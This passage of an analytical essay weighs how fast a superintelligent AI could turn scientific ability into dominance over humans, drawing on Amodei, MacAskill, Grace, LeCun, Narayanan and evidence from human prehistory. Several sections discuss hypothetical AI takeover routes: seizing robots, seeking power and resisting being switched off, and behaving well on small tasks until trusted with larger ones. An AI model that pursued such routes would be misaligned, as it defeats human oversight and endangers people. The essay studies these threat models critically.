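| Lack of data | Particle physicists can't choose between theories without more accelerator data | Yes, if its plans need new science |
| Complexity | Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead | Yes, but its opponents can't predict it either |
| Human rules and habits | Clinical trials must meet legal requirements | Less, if it is willing to break the rules |
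| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | Yes |

Amodei says the fourth limit assumes an AI that does not want to break laws or harm people. A drug company has to wait for a clinical trial, but someone building a weapon in secret does not. A secret project faces other constraints, since it can't openly order large amounts of unusual equipment. Even so, the best-known examples of institutional delay come from medicine, and they probably overstate the delay a hostile AI would face.

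Several of the limits also weaken over time. Amodei expects other factors to hold intelligence back severely at first, but he expects AI systems to find ways around them later. For instance, they might develop laboratory methods that replace experiments on live animals, or build the larger accelerator that the physicists need.

Amodei thinks that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique. Small numbers of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Amodei concludes that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast, and so fit 50 to 100 years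 of biological progress into 5 to 10 years.

CRISPR supports Soares's view that thinking is often what is missing, but it was chosen as an example after it had succeeded. In the 1980s it was one of many curiosities, and a researcher looking for the useful ones would have had to test a good number that led nowhere.

Amodei expects AI to keep getting smarter quickly, but with diminishing effect, because the other limits remain. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objects that nobody can confidently rule out ways to speed up or avoid most of these bottlenecks. That is fair, but any such ways might take a long time to find.

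Amodei still does not think that people would be safe. His later essay *The Adolescence of Technology* describes a country of 50 million such geniuses, who take ten cognitive actions for every one that other countries take. If they chose to, they would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world". They would have no bodies, but they could take control of existing robots or design new ones, and Amodei is not sure that they would need a physical presence.

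### How waiting limits speed

Amdahl's law shows how much such delays matter. Suppose a project takes people 100 months, with 90 spent thinking and 10 spent on experiments that nobody can speed up. An AI that thinks 10,000 times faster finishes the thinking in less than seven hours. The experiments still take 10 months, so the project runs only about 10 times faster.

Let *w* be the share of the original time that nobody can shorten, which is 10% in this example. The table shows how many times faster the whole project runs for three values of *w*, at Amodei's two speeds and at the speed of 10,000 that Yudkowsky and Soares use.

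| Share nobody can shorten | Rest runs 10 times faster | 100 times faster | 10,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 99 |

If waiting accounts for 10% of the time a project would take at human speed, raising the speed of thought from 100 to 10,000 times human speed makes hardly any difference to how long the project takes. At the higher speed, cutting the waiting from 10% to 1% would make the project about ten times faster. So it mostly doesn't matter whether an AI would think a thousand or a million times faster than a person.

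But *w* describes projects as human researchers run them, and a better researcher would reduce it if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that thinking can partly replace experiments. If one good month-long experiment could replace the ten months of experiments in the example, the project would take a month and a few hours. A project can't be shorter than its longest chain of experiments in which each one depends on the last. Only evidence from laboratories can show how long such chains are.

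### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse try to account for these delays. They conclude that AI able to replace human researchers would more likely than not produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. At ten times the historical pace, the first atomic bomb test would have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission.

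Their calculation starts from the growth of research effort. They estimate that the number of AIs companies can run at a given level of ability grows about 25-fold a year, tenfold from greater efficiency and 2.5-fold from more hardware. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. Once AIs do as much research as people, total research effort should therefore start to grow far faster than it ever has.

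Progress would grow more slowly than research effort, because researchers tend to make the easier discoveries first and partly duplicate one another's work when they work at the same time. Allowing for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a century of progress in a decade requires total research effort to grow about 600-fold over the ten years, or to nearly double every year. In their conservative scenario, in which training runs stop growing and AI does not speed up its own development, effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade, which is enough for more than three hundred years of progress.

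These figures cover only thinking. To allow for experiments and equipment, MacAskill and Moorhouse round the requirement up to 1,000-fold and then multiply it by ten. The conservative scenario is still a thousand times larger.

The extra factor of ten is an assumption, and it holds only if enough thinking can overcome waiting. By Amdahl's law, if more than 10% of the time goes to waiting that nobody can shorten, no amount of extra thinking can produce a century of progress in a decade. The very large growth in research effort matters only if the AIs can use it to reduce the waiting.

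MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI can speed up research even when experiments are the bottleneck. It would then be worthwhile to spend the equivalent of millions of years of human research on designing the best experiments. Simulations could replace physical tests in some fields. Companies would also have strong reasons to run more experiments, first by reassigning human workers and later by using robots.

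They add that the slowest field does not limit overall progress, which is an average across fields. Medicine could stand still while mathematics, computer science and computational biology advanced by more than a century. This defends their claim well, but dominance depends on which fields advance. A century of progress in mathematics would give an AI much less power over people than the same progress in weapons or manufacturing, unless it could use the mathematics for something like an attack on computer networks.

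They treat slow institutions mostly as a danger. They ask readers to imagine the last hundred years with the same technological change but everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Parliaments and armies would have had to respond to the atomic bomb on that schedule. Human slowness can delay an AI that needs people's cooperation, but it also delays the people who might want to stop it.

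### Erdil and Patel in November 2026

The same dispute about bottlenecks arises within AI research, where the scarce resource is often computing power for experiments. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project discuss a "software-only singularity", in which AIs find ever better ways to use a roughly fixed supply of chips and real-world data. This might produce ten years of progress in about six months.

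Erdil thinks there is not enough evidence to expect this and gives it a 10–20% chance in the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo thinks AI is slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027.

Even Erdil's sceptical forecast has shortened. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* reports that he earlier expected it to take 30 to 35 years or more before AI drives substantial economic growth. His later estimate concerns a different event, so the change may be smaller than it looks. Patel writes that Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed on more than expected, including that civilisation needs a plan in either case.

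Patel's own view changed more sharply. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel was "moderately bearish in the short term", partly because AI companies were still teaching models one skill at a time. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (13 November 2026), Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

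Progress in mathematics was a large part of the reason. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. About three years later, a model solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in 88 hours. Patel thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that AI does best, because researchers can quickly check whether a change has worked, for example by measuring how well a model predicts text it has never seen. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel expects such AI researchers to make as much progress in a single year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6.

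In terms of Amdahl's law, Patel picked fields where *w* is small. Mathematics requires almost no physical waiting, and AI research requires mainly computing time. Success in these fields is good evidence that AI could become superhuman at science soon, but much weaker evidence of how quickly such an AI could then develop a new material or a weapon. Patel's and Erdil's forecasts both mostly concern the building clock.

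### Three months or ten years

Suppose an AI with the necessary ability would need three months to develop decisive technology if MIRI is right, and ten years if experiments and factories hold it back. The delays would make development take 40 times as long, but the AI would still be a thousand times faster than humans if they took even ten thousand years to turn their abilities into dominance over other species. Someone can therefore accept most of the delays in this section and still accept step 5 of the argument.

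The difference matters much more for what people could do in the meantime. For most of those ten years, the AI would probably depend on power stations and factories run by people, who could cut it off if they discovered what it was doing and agreed to act. Three months would leave them little time to discover it or reach agreement.

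## The case that ability does not turn into power by itself

Some critics could accept MIRI's figure of three months, but they doubt that an AI able to invent decisive technology could use it against anyone. An invention gives power only to those who can build and use it, and at first people would own the factories, the money and the power stations. Several of these objections would apply even if the AI were superhuman at every science. Others apply only if the AI is slightly better than the best human, so they are really objections to step 3 of the argument, the claim that an AI could be far better than humans at producing technology.

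### Moths, emus and cats

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) compares elephants with gnats, much as AI Impacts compares them with moths, and adds that elephants do not obviously have more control over the environment than gnats do.

Elephants have almost no technology. They also seldom want the same thing as moths, so the two rarely come into conflict. When an elephant eats a branch covered in caterpillars, it prevails because it is large.

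Moths still damage people's clothes despite insecticides, because moths are small, numerous and hard to find. Even a huge technological advantage doesn't make every opponent easy to defeat. This is only limited reassurance for humans, who are large and mostly live in towns, so they would be easier to find than moths.

In *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, a comic talk to web developers, Maciej Ceglowski (2016) gives an example of the cleverer side losing despite its technology. In 1932, Australian soldiers with machine guns set out to kill emus and help struggling farmers. The birds scattered, avoided pitched battles and, as Ceglowski tells it, won the war.

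This example does bear on the claim in step 2 that modest technological gaps have often been decisive. A technological lead helps only if the technology suits the task. The soldiers had an enormous lead and still failed, because machine guns work poorly against birds spread over a large area.

But Australians still decided how much land to farm and how much to leave to the emus, so winning the campaign did not give the emus dominance. The government had also used very little of its strength, because damaged crops did not justify more. A side that was far better at engineering and cared more about the result could have responded to the first failure with a better tool, such as a fence.

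An AI that still depends on human infrastructure might not get a second attempt if its first attack failed, because the survivors could cut off its electricity. The Australian army did not face a similar risk when its campaign against emus failed, since the emus could not attack its bases.

Ceglowski also imagines Stephen Hawking trying to get a cat into a carrier. However well Hawking models the cat's mind, he can't talk it into the carrier. Albert Einstein could use force, but then his intelligence would hardly matter. An AI running on a server would start out more like Hawking, because it would have no body and would have to get what it wanted by talking to people.

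The computer scientists Barak and Edelman similarly argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022) that being cleverer soon stops helping when you try to persuade a dog to give up a bone or a child to give up a toy.

These are good reasons to doubt that an AI could talk anyone into anything. They apply less to an AI that works through technology, because it can pay people for ordinary work without persuading them to act against their interests. Similarly, owners can't talk a cat into visiting the vet, but they can use a carrier, and most cats that need a vet eventually see one.

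### Clever people and powerful people

The cleverest people do not run the world either. According to Grace, people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Elected politicians are only somewhat cleverer than the people they represent, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major influence on world affairs.

Barak and Edelman cite figures for Swedish men who took cognitive tests for the army. The table shows how far the average man in each occupation scored above the average for all men, and how much he earned.

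| Occupation | Standard deviations above average | Annual earnings (Swedish kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees | 0.85 | 1,926,000 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802,000 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568,000 |
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640,000 |

Barak and Edelman argue that skill at processing information is not the key to leading a company or a country. If it were, leaders should come from the top 0.1% of the population in that skill, about three standard deviations above average, but they are far below that level.

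Grace uses chess to answer the possible reply that people are too alike in intelligence for the differences to show their full effect. The best and worst human players are about 2,000 rating points apart, and an amateur is, by rough guesses, 400 to 2,800 points above a player who moves at random. Human ability therefore covers a good part of the scale, at least in chess.

A better reply is that all these people use much the same technology. A Swedish doctor may be cleverer than the prime minister, but the doctor doesn't have weapons a century ahead of the army's. The figures show that intelligence gives people only a modest advantage when they compete for positions within one society, but they don't cover a competitor that could produce its own technology, which is the case steps 2 and 3 describe.

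### Von Neumann at Los Alamos

Grace also argues against that possibility. Human knowledge accumulates over generations, so each person contributes almost nothing to the total. Someone twice as clever as everyone else can buy a larger share of the technology that everyone has produced, but doesn't get technology that is twice as good.

The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the most gifted scientists of the century. Grace thinks that people who expect a slightly superhuman AI to produce fantastic new weapons are comparing it with one person when they should be comparing it with a whole project, and so are wrong by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

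Grace uses "superhuman" to mean only somewhat more capable than the most capable human. One such AI would probably sell its work like any other expert, so society would get most of the benefit, the AI's owners would get the pay, and the AI itself might gain very little.

Running many copies of an AI would overcome much of this objection. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 7 million digital workers in 2025, enough to staff the Manhattan Project seventy times if AIs could do the work. But most of the project's workers built and ran plants, which software can't do from a data centre.

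Grace accepts that the total amount of thinking matters. AIs that together were slightly more capable than von Neumann probably could not take over the world, but AIs as capable as a million present-day civilisations probably could, and the range in between is enormous. The outcome would also depend on how much effort the AIs spent on gaining power rather than on the work their owners gave them.

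Even a single AI could get ahead of all humanity in a field where results depend on the few best people. Suppose the best mathematicians can solve problems up to difficulty 9 but no harder. Then humanity as a whole can't solve a problem of difficulty 10, and an AI that can is ahead of everyone together despite being only slightly better than the best mathematician. Science probably includes some problems of this kind and many that mainly need more people working on them.

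Grace also questions how much room for improvement there is above the human level, which she calls headroom. Nobody can play noughts and crosses better than a competent adult, and forks are already about 95% as good as they can be. An AI probably couldn't forecast the weather much further ahead than people can. But Grace expects plenty of headroom in contests, where each side only has to be better than the other. War is such a contest, so the lack of headroom in some other tasks is not very reassuring.

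Jenner and Treutlein reply point by point in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* (2022), arguing that existing work already answers Grace's objections or that a slightly different version of the original argument avoids them. In the Manhattan Project example, the argument could assume a large population of AIs, each far better than any human scientist, instead of one AI that is slightly better. Grace's objection is then much weaker, although someone would still have to build the plants.

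Grace's comparison with corporations does not depend on how clever the AI is. Large companies pursue goals, seek power and do things no individual could, and their goals differ from those of humanity as a whole. If that were enough to take control of the world, we would expect them to have done it already. She concludes that anyone who makes the argument about AI needs to explain what makes AI different.

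Companies may be a poor guide to what an AI could do, because they consist of people, who can refuse orders, leak secrets and change jobs, and who think only at human speed. Copies of an AI might do none of these things, and might think faster. Companies have not always been harmless either. The East India Company ruled much of India with its own army.

### Planning in an unpredictable world

Barak and Edelman concede much more than Grace does. They expect AI to surpass people at software engineering, hacking and at least some parts of scientific discovery. For the sake of argument, they also assume an AI that far outperforms all of today's humans in many fields. They still doubt that it could take control, because control requires long-term strategy, where they expect extra intelligence to add little.

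Barak and Edelman compare strategy with weather forecasting. A sophisticated model easily beats a simple one for the next few days, but its advantage shrinks in longer forecasts. Eventually neither does better than a rule of thumb, such as the average for the time of year. Companies and countries involve many people who react to one another, so they expect a similar limit on predicting what companies and countries will do.

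They therefore distinguish short-term goals from long-term ones. Designing a bridge is a short-term goal in their sense, even if the bridge lasts a century, because engineers can test the design before building it. Raising a company's value over the next decade is a long-term goal, because nobody can judge the strategy with confidence until the company tries it. Taking over the world would be a long-term goal too. It might involve founding several companies, winning elections in several countries and building laboratories in secret.

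Barak and Edelman imagine two firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other consists entirely of AIs. They expect the AI engineers to be far better than human ones, but they doubt that the AI chief executive would have much advantage over the human one. A contest between humans and an ambitious AI would be similar, because the humans would also have AI engineers.

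Unpredictable events can ruin a long plan even when each step is likely to succeed. Suppose a plan has twenty steps and fails if any one of them fails. If each step has a 90% chance of success, the plan works about 12% of the time. If each has a 99% chance, it works about 82% of the time. Raising the odds of each step from 90% to 99% would therefore help a planner greatly, but if Barak and Edelman are right, intelligence often couldn't achieve this, because many failures come from events nobody could have foreseen.

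However, a planner can revise its plan after each surprise, and better technology may reduce the number of steps. Humans came to dominate lions by solving one immediate problem after another, not by following a long-term plan. A spear, for example, was useful the day someone made it. A weapon is also a short-term product in Barak and Edelman's sense, since its designers can test it on its own merits. Their argument therefore implies that AI would be very good at designing weapons.

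One commenter on the essay pointed out that an AI would need only one successful strategy, while Barak and Edelman would have to show that none could work. Another objected that science often needs long-term vision too. For example, the mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined how one might prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes, long before Grigori Perelman turned that outline into a proof.

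The objection is still strong even for an AI that is superhuman at every science. It is strongest if a takeover would require years of politics and secrecy, and weakest if it would require only a single invention that the AI could quickly put to use. Which of these is true depends on more than the AI's technical ability.

### LeCun's clever staff

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who then led AI research at Meta, argued on Twitter in 2023 that equating intelligence with dominance is "the main fallacy of the whole debate". He expects AI systems to become more intelligent than humans but remain subservient to them. In his view, humans would still be the "apex species" because they would set the agenda.

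LeCun thinks the desire to dominate has nothing to do with intelligence. Evolution gave it to social animals that live in hierarchies, such as chimpanzees, baboons and wolves. Orangutans are clever but not social, and LeCun says they have no such desire. He also points out that politicians and business leaders often have staff who are smarter than they are, and that most of those staff don't want the leader's job. He says engineers would design AIs to be like those staff. Ceglowski gives the example of a brilliant roommate who did little but smoke cannabis and play World of Warcraft.

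This objection is mostly about motive, which the five steps leave open. It is incomplete even as a claim about motive, because power is useful for almost any goal. An AI trying to cure a disease would need laboratories and money, and it would fail if someone switched it off halfway through. It could therefore have reason to seek resources and resist interference without caring about status. To illustrate how such conflicts arise, Grace describes one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes could satisfy them both, but they might still fight over the energy needed to make them.

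But Grace doubts that this reasoning applies to most goals, because whether power is worth seeking depends on how much effort it takes to get. She would like some good romance, for example, and controlling the universe would presumably help, but it would take far more effort than finding a date is worth.

An AI only as capable as its owners might find it much easier to cooperate with them than to fight them. Superhuman engineering would give it far better technology and make fighting easier, so cooperation might lose that advantage. LeCun's objection may therefore become weaker as AI becomes more capable, even if AIs never acquire anything like a baboon's drive to dominate.

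The comparison with staff has a similar problem. Many employees are loyal, but police, courts and colleagues would also stop most of those who tried to seize control. Some dictators began as trusted subordinates. LeCun's example can't show how much of the leader's safety comes from the employee's character and how much from the institutions around them.

### Capability and power

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor base their argument mainly on institutions. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they define power as the ability to modify one's environment and distinguish it from capability, or what a system can do. They compare AI with electricity, which transformed society over decades while people stayed in control of it.

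Narayanan and Kapoor agree that technology made humans powerful, which is close to step 1 of the argument. People today differ very little biologically from their distant ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the argument about who would control the technology that AI helps to create.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe the feared sequence in two steps. Growing capability gives an AI more power, and that power then leads to a loss of human control. People who worry about superintelligence usually see little hope of preventing the first step, so they try to make sure that a powerful AI would have good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent the first step by keeping capable systems from gaining much power.

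They suggest many ways to do this. Organisations can give each system access only to what it needs for its task, audit its work, make its actions reversible and install automatic cut-offs. They can also require a system to perform well on unimportant tasks before trusting it with important ones. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, partly because companies could not safely let them learn by crashing. One company, Cruise, lost its licence because it was too aggressive.

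Cruise needed permission because it was running cars on public roads. Its case shows that institutions can restrain a company that operates in the open, but it is weaker evidence about a system that hides what it is doing. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, and they expect AI to help detect it as well as commit it. They may be right, but a sufficiently capable and patient AI could perform perfectly on unimportant tasks until someone trusted it with an important one.

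Such an AI could meanwhile gain power without seizing it. theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, argues that the dispute depends entirely on whether AI can do everything better than a person can, including managing other AIs. If it can, companies will have strong reasons to give it more authority. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* asks what role would be left for people if AI made most of the decisions of a chief executive such as Apple's Tim Cook. An institution that depends on AIs for most of its decisions would have difficulty restraining them.

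Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence in institutions depends partly on a lower estimate of what AI will be able to do. They see no useful sense in which AI would be more intelligent than people working with AI, and they consider superintelligence, as people usually conceive it, incoherent. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They write that if AI won't be much more capable than people with AI tools, controlling it would be much easier.

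The two predictions could hold even if an AI were superhuman at engineering, since a brilliant engineer can be a mediocre forecaster. But the broader claim about people working with AI would fail if the AI could make discoveries that its human partners did not understand. The institutional controls would still exist, but one of the main reasons to expect them to work would be gone.

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) has since defended this view as correct "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for example because AI begins to improve itself. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect human and organisational change to set the pace. They say institutions are an important source of stability but need serious reform.

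Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between tasks where success is easy to check and open-ended ones such as deciding what to research. In their first test of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced. This is evidence about present systems and doesn't establish a permanent limit. They plan to repeat the test regularly with newer models.

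*AI as Normal Technology* also leaves out military AI, because it involves secret capabilities and needs a separate analysis. Armies do not follow the same rules as hospitals or car companies, and a government at war may give a system more power because it is dangerous. The essay's account of how institutions restrain AI therefore does not cover the technology most likely to determine who gains dominance.

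## What made humans dominant, and how long it took

Step 5 of the argument is that an AI could gain dominance sooner after acquiring the ability than humans did. Fossils, genes and ancient campsites let us date most of the human past fairly well, but it is harder to tell which of those dates mark when humans acquired the ability and which mark when they became dominant.

### A late start

The oldest known fossils of our species, *Homo sapiens*, come from Africa and are more than 300,000 years old. *Age of the oldest known Homo sapiens from eastern Africa* dates that region's oldest remains of our species to at least 233,000 years ago, give or take 22,000. *Early hominins from Morocco basal to the Homo sapiens lineage* (Hublin, Lefèvre and colleagues, 2026) describes jaws, teeth and vertebrae from a cave in Casablanca that are about 773,000 years old and may belong to a population close to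 our ancestors.

For most of the time since, people lived almost entirely in Africa. Some left about 125,000 years ago, when the deserts to the north-east were wetter, but people outside Africa today carry no detectable trace of them. Hallett, Leonardi and colleagues (2025), in *Major expansion in the human niche preceded out of Africa dispersal*, date the lasting migration to about 50,000 years ago. A genetic study, *Genomic evidence supports the “long chronology” for the peopling of Sahul*, dates the origin of the non-African lineages to 67,000 to 69,000 years ago.

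To find out why the later migration succeeded, Hallett and colleagues collected 479 dated layers from archaeological sites across Africa and matched each one with the reconstructed climate of its time and place. They compared a statistical model in which people always needed the same conditions with one in which those needs could change. The second model did clearly better in 91 of 100 runs. From about 70,000 years ago, people were spreading into both forests and deserts that they had seldom used before.

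The team does not credit a particular invention or a sudden gain in intelligence. Complex weapons and symbolic behaviour were much older than the migration, and the large, cumulative changes in what people made came after it.

Farming came later still. *The archaeology of climate change* dates the first signs of domestication to about 12,000 years ago, and *Circling the drain* estimates that about 4 million people were alive 11,000 years ago. Industry is roughly 250 years old. If the 300,000 years of *Homo sapiens* were compressed into one day, people would leave Africa for good at about eight in the evening, start farming a little after eleven and build factories in the last 72 seconds.

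### Who killed the mammoths?

The loss of large animals may be the first sign of human power on a world scale. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) reports that only 11 of the 57 species of plant-eating land mammals that weighed a tonne or more survived. Mammoths, giant ground sloths and a giant marsupial died out, and so did sabre-toothed cats and many other predators.

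People have argued about the cause of these extinctions for more than two hundred years. Svenning and colleagues blame humans, mainly because of the pattern of the losses. No other extinction in the last 66 million years hit large animals so hard while leaving small animals and plants almost unaffected. The losses happened at very different times in different places, and in every climate from the Arctic to the tropics. They were moderate in Africa south of the Sahara, where animals had always lived alongside humans, and almost total in Australia and its neighbours.

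Genetic evidence from surviving species fits the same account. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* reconstructs the past population sizes of 139 large species from their genomes and finds declines in 91% of them. The declines became widespread between 76,000 and 32,000 years ago, which matches the spread of humans better than it matches changes in climate. The study estimates that the total mass of large animals has fallen by 92–95% over the past 50,000 years.

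The strongest case that climate caused the extinctions comes from North America, which lost about 80% of its genera of large mammals. In *Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines*, Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt (2021) used counts of radiocarbon-dated remains as a stand-in for the numbers of people and animals between 15,000 and 11,700 years ago. If hunters were responsible, animals should have become scarcer as people became more common. They found no such relationship, but animal numbers did fall when temperatures fell. They add that archaeologists have found few sites where people killed these animals.

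Broughton and Weitzel (2018) had applied a different method to the same collection of dates in *Population reconstructions for humans and megafauna suggest mixed causes*, and linked three extinctions to hunting and five to climate. Critics then argued that no accurate stand-in for population size exists for this period, and Stewart and colleagues defended theirs in 2022.

The worldwide pattern seems stronger evidence than the North American correlations. Even a small number of hunters could do great damage, because very large animals breed slowly. An elephant has a calf only every four or five years, so a herd can shrink even if people rarely kill one. The effect of hunting could therefore easily go undetected in a test of whether mammoth numbers fell as human numbers rose.

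Whether hunters or the climate killed the mammoths makes only a limited difference to the comparison with AI. If hunters did, humans could destroy most large species long before they farmed, but they had much less control over mammoths than a farmer has over cattle. A farmer decides how many cattle to breed, whereas hunters presumably wanted more mammoths the next year and had no way to arrange it. If the climate killed the mammoths, human power came even later.

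New Zealand shows how quickly humans could dominate another species once they had the technology. Polynesian settlers arrived near the end of the thirteenth century and found moas, flightless birds that had never encountered humans. Some species stood taller than a person. Holdaway and Jacomb (2000), in *Rapid Extinction of the Moas*, calculated that the birds were gone in less than a hundred years. The canoes, weapons and hunting skills that the settlers brought had taken their ancestors thousands of years to develop, so nearly all of the delay in this case came from developing the technology rather than using it.

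### Five per cent

The way mammal biomass is divided between species gives a rough measure of human dominance. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimates that humans contain about 0.06 billion tonnes of carbon, livestock 0.1 billion and wild mammals 0.007 billion, so wild mammals make up about 4% of the total. Newer estimates by Lior Greenspoon and colleagues, used in Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world’s mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025), put wild mammals at 5%, humans at 36%, and livestock and pets at 59%; dogs, including strays, weigh about as much as all wild land mammals.

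The table gives the approximate history for land mammals, in millions of tonnes, from the figures that Our World in Data has collected.

| Date | Wild land mammals | Humans and domesticated mammals | Wild share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 years ago | 120 | almost none | almost 100% |
| 10,000 years ago | 90 | almost none | almost 100% |
| 1850 | 50 | 200 | 20% |
| Today | about 20 | about 1,050 | 2% |

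The total weight of wild land mammals has fallen by about 100 million tonnes. About 30 million tonnes of that loss came in the 90,000 years before farming spread, 40 million between then and 1850, and 30 million since 1850. Humans and their animals have gained four fifths of their present total weight since 1850. At sea, almost all of the loss came in the industrial era. The Weizmann Institute's *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025) reports that marine mammals fell from about 130 million tonnes in 1850 to 40 million, mostly because of whaling in the mid-twentieth century.

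The older figures are very uncertain. Our World in Data gives a range of 25% to 50% for the loss by 10,000 years ago, and *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* disputes the estimate of early animal numbers that Bar-On and colleagues used. If there were originally more wild animals than they estimated, the decline has been larger.

Today's figures are also uncertain, because detailed counts exist for only about 6% of land mammal species. Using a different method, Santini and colleagues estimate 55 million tonnes for just 158 species. *Reply to Santini et al* (Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) calls this unreasonably high, but even that would be only about 5% of the total mass of the world's mammals.

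Total biomass alone doesn't show which species is dominant. Termites together weigh about as much as humans do, and cattle weigh slightly more. Cattle biomass reflects human dominance only because people decide how many cattle there will be, where they live and when they die.

### Sixty thousand years or three hundred thousand

If people had the necessary ability as soon as *Homo sapiens* appeared, and became dominant only with industry, they took about 300,000 years. If the ability dates from the move into new habitats 70,000 years ago, and dominance from the loss of most large animals by about 12,000 years ago, they took about 58,000 years. Counting from the start of farming gives about 12,000 years, which might be the shortest defensible figure.

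An AI system that took ten years to gain dominance would be 1,200 times faster than humans on the shortest of these figures and 30,000 times faster on the longest. The modest version of step 5 is therefore well supported. But if humans were slow for reasons that don't apply to an AI, we can't estimate its speed by scaling the 300,000 years up or down. The reasons for the delay therefore matter more than its exact length.

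### Three times the brain

One explanation of human dominance is that individual people are much cleverer than other animals. Humans and chimpanzees are close relatives, but a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. Humans have travelled to the moon, while chimpanzees use stones to crack nuts. If tripling brain size made that difference, another improvement of similar size might make as large a difference again. Yudkowsky's reply to Christiano about chimpanzees uses the same reasoning.

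Brain size explains the timing of human dominance poorly. Early *Homo sapiens* already had brains about as large as ours, and so did Neanderthals, who never farmed or built a town. Brains have not grown in the last 50,000 years, when most of the rise to dominance took place. A large brain may have been necessary, but people had one for hundreds of thousands of years before most of that rise.

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Esther Herrmann, Josep Call and colleagues compared individual minds by giving the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. Some tests were about the physical world, such as following a hidden reward, judging which of two amounts was larger, or choosing a tool that would work. Others were social, such as learning a solution by watching someone, or understanding what a person's pointing or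 gaze meant.

| | Physical tests, correct | Social tests, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Children | about 68% | about 74% |
| Chimpanzees | about 68% | about 33–36% |
| Orangutans | about 59% | about 33–36% |

The children were level with chimpanzees on physical problems and about twice as good at social ones. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have been ahead on both. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans evolved special skills for learning from others, which children use to learn the rest of what they need from the people around them.

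The social tests were less fair to the apes, as Frans de Waal, Christophe Boesch and colleagues (2008) objected in *Comparing Social Skills of Children and Apes*. A human ran the tests, so the children dealt with their own species and the apes with a different one. The children were also only two and a half. A grown engineer is far better than any chimpanzee at physical problems, and the results can't be used to determine how much of that later advantage comes from schooling and how much from further brain development.

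Vinding goes further and says chimpanzees have better working memory than humans. The claim comes from tests in which a young chimpanzee remembered where numerals had briefly appeared on a screen. Silberberg and Kearns (2009) found that people who practised the same task could do as well, so it is safer to say that chimpanzees are closer to humans in working memory than most people expect.

### Knowing how to eat nardoo

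The rival explanation is cumulative culture, the knowledge and skill that build up over generations because people learn from one another. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson have modeled this process mathematically since the 1980s, and the anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives the best-known account of it in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). On this view, individual humans are not especially impressive animals, but they do well because they inherit thousands of techniques that none of them could have invented alone.

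Henrich supports this with stories of lost explorers. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills ran short of food at Cooper Creek in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The explorers saw them eat cakes made from nardoo, a fern, and began to make their own. But raw nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and the explorers did not prepare it the way the Yandruwandha did. Burke and Wills ate plenty of it, grew weaker and died. John King, the last of their party at the creek, went to live with the Yandruwandha and survived.

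Such a recipe can develop without anyone understanding the chemistry. People who happen to prepare a food better stay healthier, and others imitate them. In *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology* (2019), Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues tested whether technology can improve this way. Volunteers slid a weight along each of a wheel's four spokes to make the wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The wheel's speed depends on how far the weights are from the centre and how unevenly they sit around the wheel at the start.

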